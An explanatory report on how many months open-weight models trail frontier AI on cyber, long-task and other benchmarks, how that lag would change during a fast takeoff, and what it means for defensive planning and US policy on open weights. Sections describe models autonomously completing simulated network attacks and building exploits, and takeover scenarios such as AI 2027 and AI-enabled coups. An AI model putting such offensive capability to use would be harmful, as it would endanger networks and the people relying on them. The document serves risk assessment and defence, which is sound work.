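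The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses its own tests to measure the lag on cyber tasks. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The shorter end of the new range comes from 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are for people with a technical background but little cyber experience, and the hardest need more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as closed models released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

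The longer lags come from simulated exercises in which a model must complete many connected steps. UK AISI estimates that the main exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that exercise, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't led the field even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag was more than seven months.

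UK AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stops making progress because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If losing track is the cause, the extra lag would show up in other long tasks too.

CAISI's tests also place GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. By October, however, Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Epoch AI figure includes time that passed after the open-weight model's release. It compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model available in mid-October, with the closed models of March and April. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, and it scored just below GPT-5.5, from late April. At release, it was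 therefore at most about four months behind GPT-5.5. The rest of the lag built up as closed models improved and no better open-weight model was released. Some scores on the cyber index also rest on only a few tests.

Kimi K3 doesn't have a comparable figure yet. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it more capable than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models, and did not give its lag in months.

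Epoch AI's furniture test measures visual and spatial reasoning, which has little to do with exams or programming. Models answer questions about 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. If each photo counts once, a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about 6 points. The best score rose about 5 points a month, so the estimated lag could easily be off by a month or two.

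METR's measure covers long tasks more generally. In November 2025, METR found that Kimi K2 Thinking could complete 58-minute tasks half the time, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months before Kimi. Yet on MMLU-Pro, Kimi scored only half a point below GPT-5, which was three months old.

Mozilla's newer fit to METR's data gives a much shorter lag of 4.4 months. In that fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio of

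2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

Mozilla calculates that when closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle tasks of about seven hours. It calls this calculation a simplified reproduction, and it has some interest in a short lag because it supports open models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that METR has found it increasingly difficult to measure the strongest models. Exact lags at the frontier are therefore harder to trust, even with METR's own data.

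| Kind of task | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cyber tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | At release |
| Separate cyber tasks (UK AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | At release |
| Long cyber exercises (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | At release |
| Long cyber exercises (UK AISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months | At release |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
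| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Long tasks (METR) | Kimi K2 Thinking | Over 8 months | At release |
| Long tasks (Mozilla's fit) | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months | September 2026 |

### Why private tests give longer lags

In spring 2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public exams and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leaked questions probably can't account for all of this difference, though they are the simplest explanation. Small models gained 2.7 points a month on GPQA Diamond, so leaks would have to inflate scores by about 11 points to explain a four-month difference. That is more than the largest drop in the GSM1k study, although the comparison is rough because it mixes two exams and two groups of models.

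A developer can also aim its training at the kinds of problem that public tests contain. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of competition problems becomes good at solving them, including new ones. Testing it on new questions of the same kind therefore won't reveal a weakness that appears only on other kinds of task. V4 Pro fits this description, scoring near the frontier in mathematics but far behind it in translating programs. So does Microsoft's phi-4, which did well on new competition problems but trailed its teacher by 16 points on a broader private test.

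WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, and its questions are private. R1 came close to o1-preview on GPQA Diamond after 4.3 months, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML after 11 months. The updated R1 came closer, and three other Chinese model families then reached DeepSeek's level without passing it.

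Closed developers may also have more varied training data. They have more business customers, and so more examples of what people want from a model and where it fails. A developer without those examples has to rely more on tasks that a program can grade, which are also the easiest tasks to turn into a benchmark. That difference would put open-weight models at a disadvantage on unfamiliar work even if nobody had trained on a test. This explanation is plausible, but companies publish too little about their data for anyone to check it.

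Whether a test is private may matter less than the type of task. V4 Pro was also well behind on CAISI's public cyber test, and it is 8.5 months behind on the ECI, which relies mostly on public benchmarks. The private tests in these comparisons tend to involve long programming jobs or strange puzzles, while the public ones include most of the old exams.

The results for GLM-5.2 show how hard it is to separate the two. Gaps on easy and hard tests can be compared using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench, so this comparison shows no effect of privacy. But GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times as high on the private one. (PortBench gives partial credit, so its odds are approximate.) Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points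 on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the private one. Closed models can therefore also look better on public tests than on private ones, and the apparent effect of privacy depends on which closed model GLM-5.2 is compared with.

### Reasons the longer lags may be overstated

Private tests can also put open-weight models at an unfair disadvantage, for example when a hosting company installs them incorrectly. But CAISI's results show that faulty hosting can't fully explain the gap. CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond. With that source of error mostly removed, V4 Pro was still about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. The check could miss a fault that affects only long tasks, however, because answering a GPQA question doesn't take many rounds of tool use.

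Another objection is that some "private" tests were not private for everyone. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed developers receive the ARC puzzles whenever an evaluator runs their models over the internet. Both give closed models an advantage. Even PortBench has a mild version of this problem, because CAISI had to send its tasks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, while it ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled. Nobody has shown that either company trained on those tasks, and CAISI considers the test uncontaminated.

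Evaluators may also spend less effort to get the best out of an open-weight model. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates such models slightly, because it didn't tune anything for them. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That difference is enough to move GLM-5.2 from just above Opus 4.8 to below it on competition mathematics.

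For long tasks, the surrounding software can matter much more than the prompt. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised the average success rate on a software engineering test by almost 40 percent over a basic set-up. The difference has since shrunk. CAISI uses the same basic set-up for every model, which is fair in one sense but favors any model whose developer trained it to work with similar tools.

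Runs with equal token limits can also differ in price. A run of UK AISI's long exercise costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. The extra attempts help only if a later one has a real chance of success and the user can recognise a good result. When both conditions hold, the lag is shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens.

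In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the closed models with some of their developers' safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse more requests. The lag behind these public versions is therefore somewhat shorter in fields like cybersecurity, where refusals are common, but probably about the same in ordinary programming.

### How far exam lags understate the lag in useful work

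Nobody has measured the lag directly on a broad range of paid work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) comes closest. Epoch AI staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had one attempt and about as much background as a new employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent of the available credit. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those. That difference can't be converted into months of lag without scores for older closed models on the same tasks.

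In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the newest leading models didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. High exam scores therefore overstate the usefulness of closed models too. They make the lag look too short only to the extent that they overstate the usefulness of open-weight models more.

Other measures of office work suggest there is such a part. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, in which graders compare pieces of professional work. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and V4 Pro scored 41 percent, although V4 Pro came out about two months later. Mozilla lists both as areas where closed models still lead, and it has little reason to exaggerate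 their advantage.

There is also evidence that the difference often doesn't matter. Cloutier and colleagues argue that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 17 percent named poor model performance as a challenge with open models, while 27 percent named computing costs. A model that is eight months behind can still be good enough for a particular job if the job is easy enough, but that doesn't make the lag shorter.

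Public exams probably understate how far the best open-weight models lag in useful work by two to four months. A lag of five to six months on broad public measures would then mean a lag of roughly seven to ten months on unfamiliar or long tasks. The upper end comes from the private benchmarks of spring 2026, while CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro and Epoch AI's seven-month lag for furniture assembly are near the lower end. The adjustment should be smaller for short, well-defined tasks, since GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on UK AISI's separate cyber tasks.

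The direction of this adjustment is fairly certain, because several evaluators using different tests found the same direction and hosting problems don't explain CAISI's results. Its size is much less certain, because the estimates cover only a few models, mix lags measured at release with lags measured later, and mostly concern programming and cybersecurity.

For models that fit on one graphics card, the adjustment is almost certainly larger. They lose more points on new questions and recall far fewer facts, and their scores fell much further when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. But no evaluator has established when such a model matched an old frontier model on work like PortBench or a 20-hour exercise, so the adjustment can't be reliably estimated in months.

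## Estimating how capability would spread during a fast takeoff

How far behind followers would be in a takeoff depends on what happens to the lag when the frontier speeds up. Rearranging the earlier conversion gives

score gap = lag × speed of the frontier

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag means a gap of 7 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

Suppose AI systems take over much of the research and the frontier speeds up fourfold, to 56 points a year. If the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 56 × 0.5 = 28 points. That is about the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which took OpenAI 22 months to cover. If the gap stays at 7 points, the lag falls to 7 / 56 = 0.125 years, or 1.5 months. The fourfold speed-up is only an example, but the frontier was already rising at roughly 26 points a year between April and November 2026.

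With a fixed lag, the gap grows from 7 points to 28 over six months. During that time, followers repeat the leaders' last half-year of slow progress, gaining 14 points a year while the leaders gain 56. Followers then speed up too, and the gap stops growing. Followers could also do worse than a fixed lag implies, as the table shows for one year after the speed-up.

| What followers do | Lag | Score gap |
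|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap fixed | 1.5 months | 7 points |
| Keep the lag fixed | 6 months | 28 points |
| Speed up twofold | 7.5 months | 35 points |
| Don't speed up | 10.5 months | 49 points |

The lag is usually measured by looking back from a follower's release to when the leaders had the same score. This method would be slow to reveal the worst case, in which followers never speed up. For the first six months of the takeoff, these followers score exactly the same as followers with a fixed lag, because both are matching models from before the takeoff. The measured lag is six months in both cases. By the end of those six months, the leaders are 28 points ahead. Followers with a fixed lag will reach the leaders' current score in another six months, while followers who never speed up will need two years.

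### What happened when progress sped up in 2024

AI progress has already sped up once since open-weight models began to follow the frontier closely. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Its later analysis finds that reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 let us check how this affected followers. The table gives the difference between the best score on the index and the best open-weight score, averaged over every day in each period.

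| Period | Frontier trend | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 6 points a year | 6.5 points |
| September 2024 to July 2025 | 14 points a year | 6.3 points |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | 14 points a year | 7.7 points |

Frontier scores rose more than twice as fast in the last period as in the first, but the gap grew by only about a fifth. Dividing each gap by the frontier's rate of improvement gives a lag of 13 months in the first period and less than seven in the last. The gap therefore stayed much closer to constant than the lag did.

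The pace of releases also suggests that catch-up time shrinks as frontier development speeds up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that leading companies released a model every 213 days on average in the early scaling period, every 120 days in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agentic period. At those rates, open-weight developers took between two and four frontier releases to catch up in each period. The catch-up times depend heavily on which models are compared, so the pattern is only suggestive. Dborin's average over 18 measures is flat, which is evidence for a fixed lag instead.

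A takeoff may not follow the example of 2024, for two reasons. First, open-weight developers were also spending much more by then, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B closed most of the gap largely through its size. Second, and more importantly, the speed-up came from a technique that others could copy, as DeepSeek did within about four months. If leaders speed up because their AI systems do research in private, followers can't get the same speed-up by learning one technique.

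### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability can spread quickly while leaders stay ahead. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise the performance a developer gets for a given investment in training compute. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

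Such an improvement has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it requires less investment. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance. The leaders also benefit from the performance effect, so they are usually the first to find the next capability. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of training data a system needs.

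In a made-up example that shows both effects, a large company invests 1,000 units a year, a smaller one 100 and a hobbyist 1. Efficiency rises tenfold every year, and a particular capability needs 10,000 units at the starting efficiency.

| Developer | Yearly investment | Reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | 1,000 | After 1 year |
| Smaller company | 100 | After 2 years |
| Hobbyist | 1 | After 4 years |

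By the time the hobbyist can reach the capability, the large company has a thousand times the resources it requires. The lag on an exam threshold measures only the access effect, because the threshold stays fixed while the leaders keep improving.

In the same example, if efficiency improved four times as fast, the smaller company would be three months behind the large one instead of twelve, but it would still have a tenth of the large company's effective compute. The fixed-gap case would hold if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The score gap would then stay the same while the lag shrinks in proportion to the speed-up.

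This result depends on everyone getting the same improvements and on the ratio between their investments staying the same. Pilz and colleagues doubt both. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, they design some of their own chips, and they have become reluctant to publish their methods. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Each of these advantages widens the gap beyond what the simple model predicts.

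A ceiling on performance narrows the gap, because once leaders have nearly solved a task, further efficiency gains barely help them and followers catch up. This has already happened on GPQA Diamond. In a takeoff, open-weight models would probably reach the ceiling of any existing exam soon after the leaders, and we could no longer learn much about newer abilities from the lag on that exam.

A narrow gap may still matter a great deal where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, because a small advantage can decide the outcome. A gap can also matter more than its size suggests if only the leader has passed a threshold of usefulness, since a follower 7 points behind may then have nothing to sell. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have little value as a mass product until they are good enough.

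### How followers could keep pace

A developer trying to match a new frontier model has to learn that a method works, find out how to use it, then train and test a model. It also needs enough compute, and it can save time by training on a stronger model's outputs. A takeoff would shorten some of these steps more than others.

Once a leader releases a product, other developers learn almost immediately that something works. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first one did. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Details also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to each other.

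Followers should also learn how to match the leaders faster, because they can use AI for their own research, either by buying access to a public closed model or by downloading an open-weight one. The price of a given score falls quickly, so a fixed budget buys more of this help every month. Distillation gives followers a further saving that leaders don't get, as long as a suitable teacher model is available.

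The training run, about three months in Ho's example, is harder to shorten. Better algorithms let a developer get more from a run of that length, but AI researchers can't make the chips calculate faster. Splitting the lag into two parts shows how much this matters:

lag = training time + other work / follower's speed-up

Suppose training takes three months of a six-month lag, and followers do everything else four times as fast while training time stays the same. The lag falls to 3 + 3/4 = 3.75 months. If frontier scores rise 56 points a year, followers are then 17.5 points behind. If followers speed up only twofold, the lag is 4.5 months and the gap is 21 points.

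A follower can therefore catch up in 1.5 months if it already has a strong base model and needs only a short round of further training, or if it has been working on the same idea in parallel, but not if it waits for the leader's release and then begins a three-month run. DeepSeek, for example, already had its base model when it built R1. But a base model from before a takeoff would soon be out of date, and followers would then have to train new ones.

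### Compute and private research

Many followers have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. Ho argues that followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage only with methods that help them more than they help the leaders.

Copying mostly doesn't favour followers, because leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models and published papers. It also doesn't remove the need for experiments, on which MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute than on final training runs. Inventing better methods doesn't clearly favour followers either. A shortage of chips encourages them to be efficient and try risky ideas, but leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, also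 save more compute in larger training runs, which favours leaders. Ho concludes that even with distillation, followers probably can't make up the whole tenfold disadvantage.

The earlier formula for turning a compute saving into a delay also works for a compute disadvantage. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a tenfold disadvantage corresponds to a lag of ln 10 / ln 24 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. If distillation offsets a factor of three, the lag is 4.5 months. The measured lag of five to six months on broad public tests is between these figures, so Ho's argument fits the data reasonably well. However, the calculation leaves out the other steps of catching up.

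A takeoff could widen the capability gap even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Ho points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 he thought this benefit was noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years.

This kind of speed-up also tends to produce a fixed lag. If a follower's AI researchers are as good as the leader's were six months ago, the follower gets the same boost six months after the leader did. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so its lag would probably grow. Techniques that leak or that everyone can copy would shorten the lag.

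With a fourfold speed-up, the gap behind the best public models therefore seems more likely to be roughly 18 to 28 points, or about four to six months, than to stay at 7 points. The 18-point estimate assumes that followers can still copy methods and speed up their own work as much as the leaders do. Followers kept the gap small in 2024, which is a reason not to estimate more than 28 points. But if leaders do most of the new research in private and followers' compute disadvantage grows, the gap would exceed 28 points.

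The lag for open-weight models also depends on which developers publish their weights. The 93-day lag that Raschka found in December 2026 is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date. If the strongest follower stops releasing its weights, the open-weight lag grows immediately, even though no developer has become less capable. Developers do change their release policies. Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024 and later prepared a closed one, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

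### Models that the public can't use

Published lags start at a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time when the developer, and sometimes selected customers, already had the model. In 2026 this shortened the published lags by months.

Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, about 150 since April according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access because the model could find security flaws, and that the US government was among those with access. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) places the model about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

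Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scores higher on the Progress Index than the related public model, Claude Fable 5. The length of the lag depends on which event starts the clock:

| Start of the count | Date | Time until Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finishes training (assumed) | Mid-February 2026 | 8.6 months |
| Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 7 months |
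| The public gets Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 4.9 months |

Cloutier and colleagues assume the February date, and Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models. Even so, counting from the public release probably leaves out more than a third of the time since Anthropic first had a model of about this level.

Anthropic also withheld some of its strongest capabilities from Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that questions on some sensitive topics go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first gave it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. An open-weight model could therefore match what the public gets on those topics and still be well behind Mythos 5. Developers trying to catch up also have no public answers from Mythos 5 to train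 on.

UK AISI warns that the lag of 4 to 7 months it measured in cyber capability doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since almost matched GPT-5.5 in Barry's comparison, but the public could use GPT-5.5, so this shows only that followers can quickly approach a jump when they can study the model that made it. Mythos Preview is the better test of whether they can do so without studying the model.

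In a takeoff, withholding a model for a month would hide more progress than it does now. If Mythos did finish training in mid-February, it was finished 114 days before Fable 5's release. That delay amounts to 4.4 points of hidden progress at 14 points a year, and would amount to 17.5 at 56 points a year. If open-weight models were also six months behind the public frontier, they would trail the leader's private models by about 45 points at the faster rate.

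Leading AI companies might hold models back for longer in a takeoff, since a model that speeds up research could be worth more to them in internal use than on sale. But competition for customers pushes them to release sooner. The two leading American companies now release models much more often than they did in 2023, and Anthropic kept a model of about this level from the public for only about two months after its limited launch.

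### What takeoff writers assume about followers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a fairly gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He argues that before anyone builds extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse version that is already very useful. His argument is about the frontier, but it also implies that if no single step is very large, a rival one or two steps behind still has a useful system.

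*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with a much faster takeoff, in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads its rivals by three to nine months. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, and by autumn 2027 the main Chinese developer is only about two months behind. But by then, OpenBrain's AI systems have sped up research so much that a two-month lag means a large difference in ability. OpenBrain also keeps its strongest models for internal use, so a lag measured on public models would miss much of its lead.

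Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put more weight on the leader's advantage. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could progress much faster than its rivals and gain a huge advantage. In another Forethought paper from the same year, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that an explosion in software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If AI progressed at three times today's speed and a follower stayed six months behind, the gap would equal a year and a half of progress at the current pace, or 21 ECI points.

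These writers disagree more about how much can happen during the lag than about how long it lasts. A follower six months behind is close to the leader in Christiano's gradual takeoff but may be far behind in the other two scenarios. None of their assumptions comes from measuring followers during a takeoff, because nobody has yet observed one at these speeds.

### Having the weights and having the chips

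Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its ability, but the number of copies they can run depends on their chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model. Someone with the same weights and a tenth of the chips could run about 20,000 copies at the same speed. Both would get the same exam score, but OpenBrain could test far more research ideas at once.

Pilz and colleagues also argue that even when leaders no longer have much better models, they can run more copies or run them faster for defence, using them to find and fix weaknesses. This helps only if defence benefits from scale. For some biological threats, a weaker model might help design a harmful agent while a better one still couldn't easily find a cure.

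A chip shortage is less of a barrier to tasks that need only a few copies of a model. At UK AISI's prices, $10,000 buys about 217 long attempts at its simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2, or more than 8,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone looking for one weakly defended network could afford that without owning a data centre. Almost no one could run a research programme with hundreds of thousands of copies, even if the weights are free. With open weights, abilities that need only a few copies would therefore spread much faster than the ability to take part in the takeoff itself.

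## Deciding what to do with the time the lag gives

Once a closed model shows a dangerous capability, society has about as long as the lag to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same capability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use it to prepare for a specific threat, because they know what criminals will soon be able to do. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), urged more work on this kind of preparation, alongside efforts to control what AI systems can do.

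Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Only a few companies with huge computing clusters can train a frontier model, so a government can keep track of them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects that any permanent attempt to stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading will likewise become more invasive and less effective.

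Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private. Researchers can forecast the capability earlier, so that work on defences starts before any model has it. Not all of those defences need AI. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, although she says she is not an expert in either field.

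Toner doubts that the approach would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Old network equipment and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Open-weight models would gain this ability on 7 August 2026 if they are four months behind, or on 7 February 2027 if they are ten months behind.

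Replacing old network equipment is one defence with a published timetable. On 5 February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with "edge devices", such as routers and firewalls, that no longer receive security fixes. IC3, the FBI's cybercrime centre, warns in a fact sheet that state-backed hackers use these devices to get into networks. The simulated attack starts with the attacker inside the network, so replacing the devices makes the earlier step of getting in harder.

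Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the time allowed for each stage. The table compares the resulting deadlines with the two dates for open-weight models.

| Stage | Deadline | With a 4-month lag | With a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the unsupported devices | 5 May 2026 | 3 months early | 9 months early |
| Replace those already past their support date | 5 February 2027 | 6 months late | 2 days early |
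| Clear the remaining devices | 5 August 2027 | 12 months late | 6 months late |

The general calculation is

months exposed = time the defence takes − head start − lag

CISA issued its order two months before Anthropic announced the model, which gave the agencies a head start. With a four-month lag, the one-year stage leaves them exposed for 12 − 2 − 4 = 6 months. An organisation that began the same work on the day of the announcement would be exposed for eight months. CISA's order doesn't cover hospitals, local governments or private companies, and many may have started later or not at all.

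The actual lag was close to the short end. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete the same simulation, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 111 days after the announcement. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

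GLM-5.3, released in August, is a better match. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on software flaws without human help, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The model was out by 21 August, so the lag for this ability was at most about four and a half months. The two models may not be equally good at it. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer.

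Anthropic used the time to let selected defenders search important software with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repaired software reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) warn in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that a published fix can itself show attackers where the flaw is. Planners need to count the time it takes to distribute a fix as well as to write it.

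So far, the results have been milder than some people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. When he made that claim, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. He became less confident after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, and now expects a costly period of turbulence. But the effects of GLM-5.3 are weak evidence about what an April leak would have done, because defenders had already spent more than four months looking for flaws when it arrived.

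### Choosing a lag for planning

Planners should use the lag measured for the skill they are concerned about. For hacking, the best current range is the 4 to 7 months that UK AISI measured on cyber tasks. A lag measured on science or medical exams could be too long or too short for hacking, because models catch up at different speeds in different subjects. UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so planners should not use them to estimate the lag for biological weapons.

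It is safer to plan for the short end of the range, because finishing a defence too late leaves systems open to attack, while finishing too early means paying for it sooner than necessary. It is also safer to start counting when a model first shows the capability, even if only selected customers can use it. Counting four months from 9 June, when the public could first use a Claude model of about this level, gives 9 October, well after GLM-5.3 came out.

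The lag for small models matters when the concern is someone working on private hardware. The largest open-weight models need specialised servers, which most people would have to rent from a company that might notice misuse. Someone running a model on a home graphics card leaves no record with such a company. Toner estimates that a capability often moves from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Measured lags are shorter, at about eight months on the Progress Index. Small models do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks, so they will probably take longer than eight months to match frontier models at carrying out network attacks, but eight months is a sensible figure for cautious planning.

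Some defences take longer to build than any plausible lag. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in a July company statement that defending against engineered viruses would take several years even in the best case. A ten-month lag would end long before such a defence was ready. Governments would have to start before a model showed it could help engineer these viruses, or find a way to delay the spread of that capability.

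### The 2026 dispute over open weights and distillation

Whether to delay that spread became a political question in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that the two companies were also privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open-weight models.

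Neither company publicly asked for a ban. An OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese advances were not an argument against openness and called for a national framework for testing models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. These statements don't rule out private lobbying for narrower limits.

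Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is an industry letter dated 24 July 2026. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and, despite the reported lobbying, OpenAI. They ask the government to avoid premature limits on open models and to pay for shared training resources. They defend ordinary distillation but accept the need for targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction from closed models. Amodei agrees on that point, so the public disagreement is mainly about testing and whether openness makes AI safer.

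The US government took a similar position on distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials backed open-weight models and legitimate distillation but called covert, large-scale distillation theft. They threatened the companies responsible with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. In August, the administration adopted a voluntary scheme for testing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release.

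Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the US government had not blacklisted the Chinese developers over distillation or banned their models from general business use. Congress was considering narrower limits. One bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence act would bar the Department of Defense from using ten named Chinese companies' models or models substantially derived from them.

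### The arguments for and against limits

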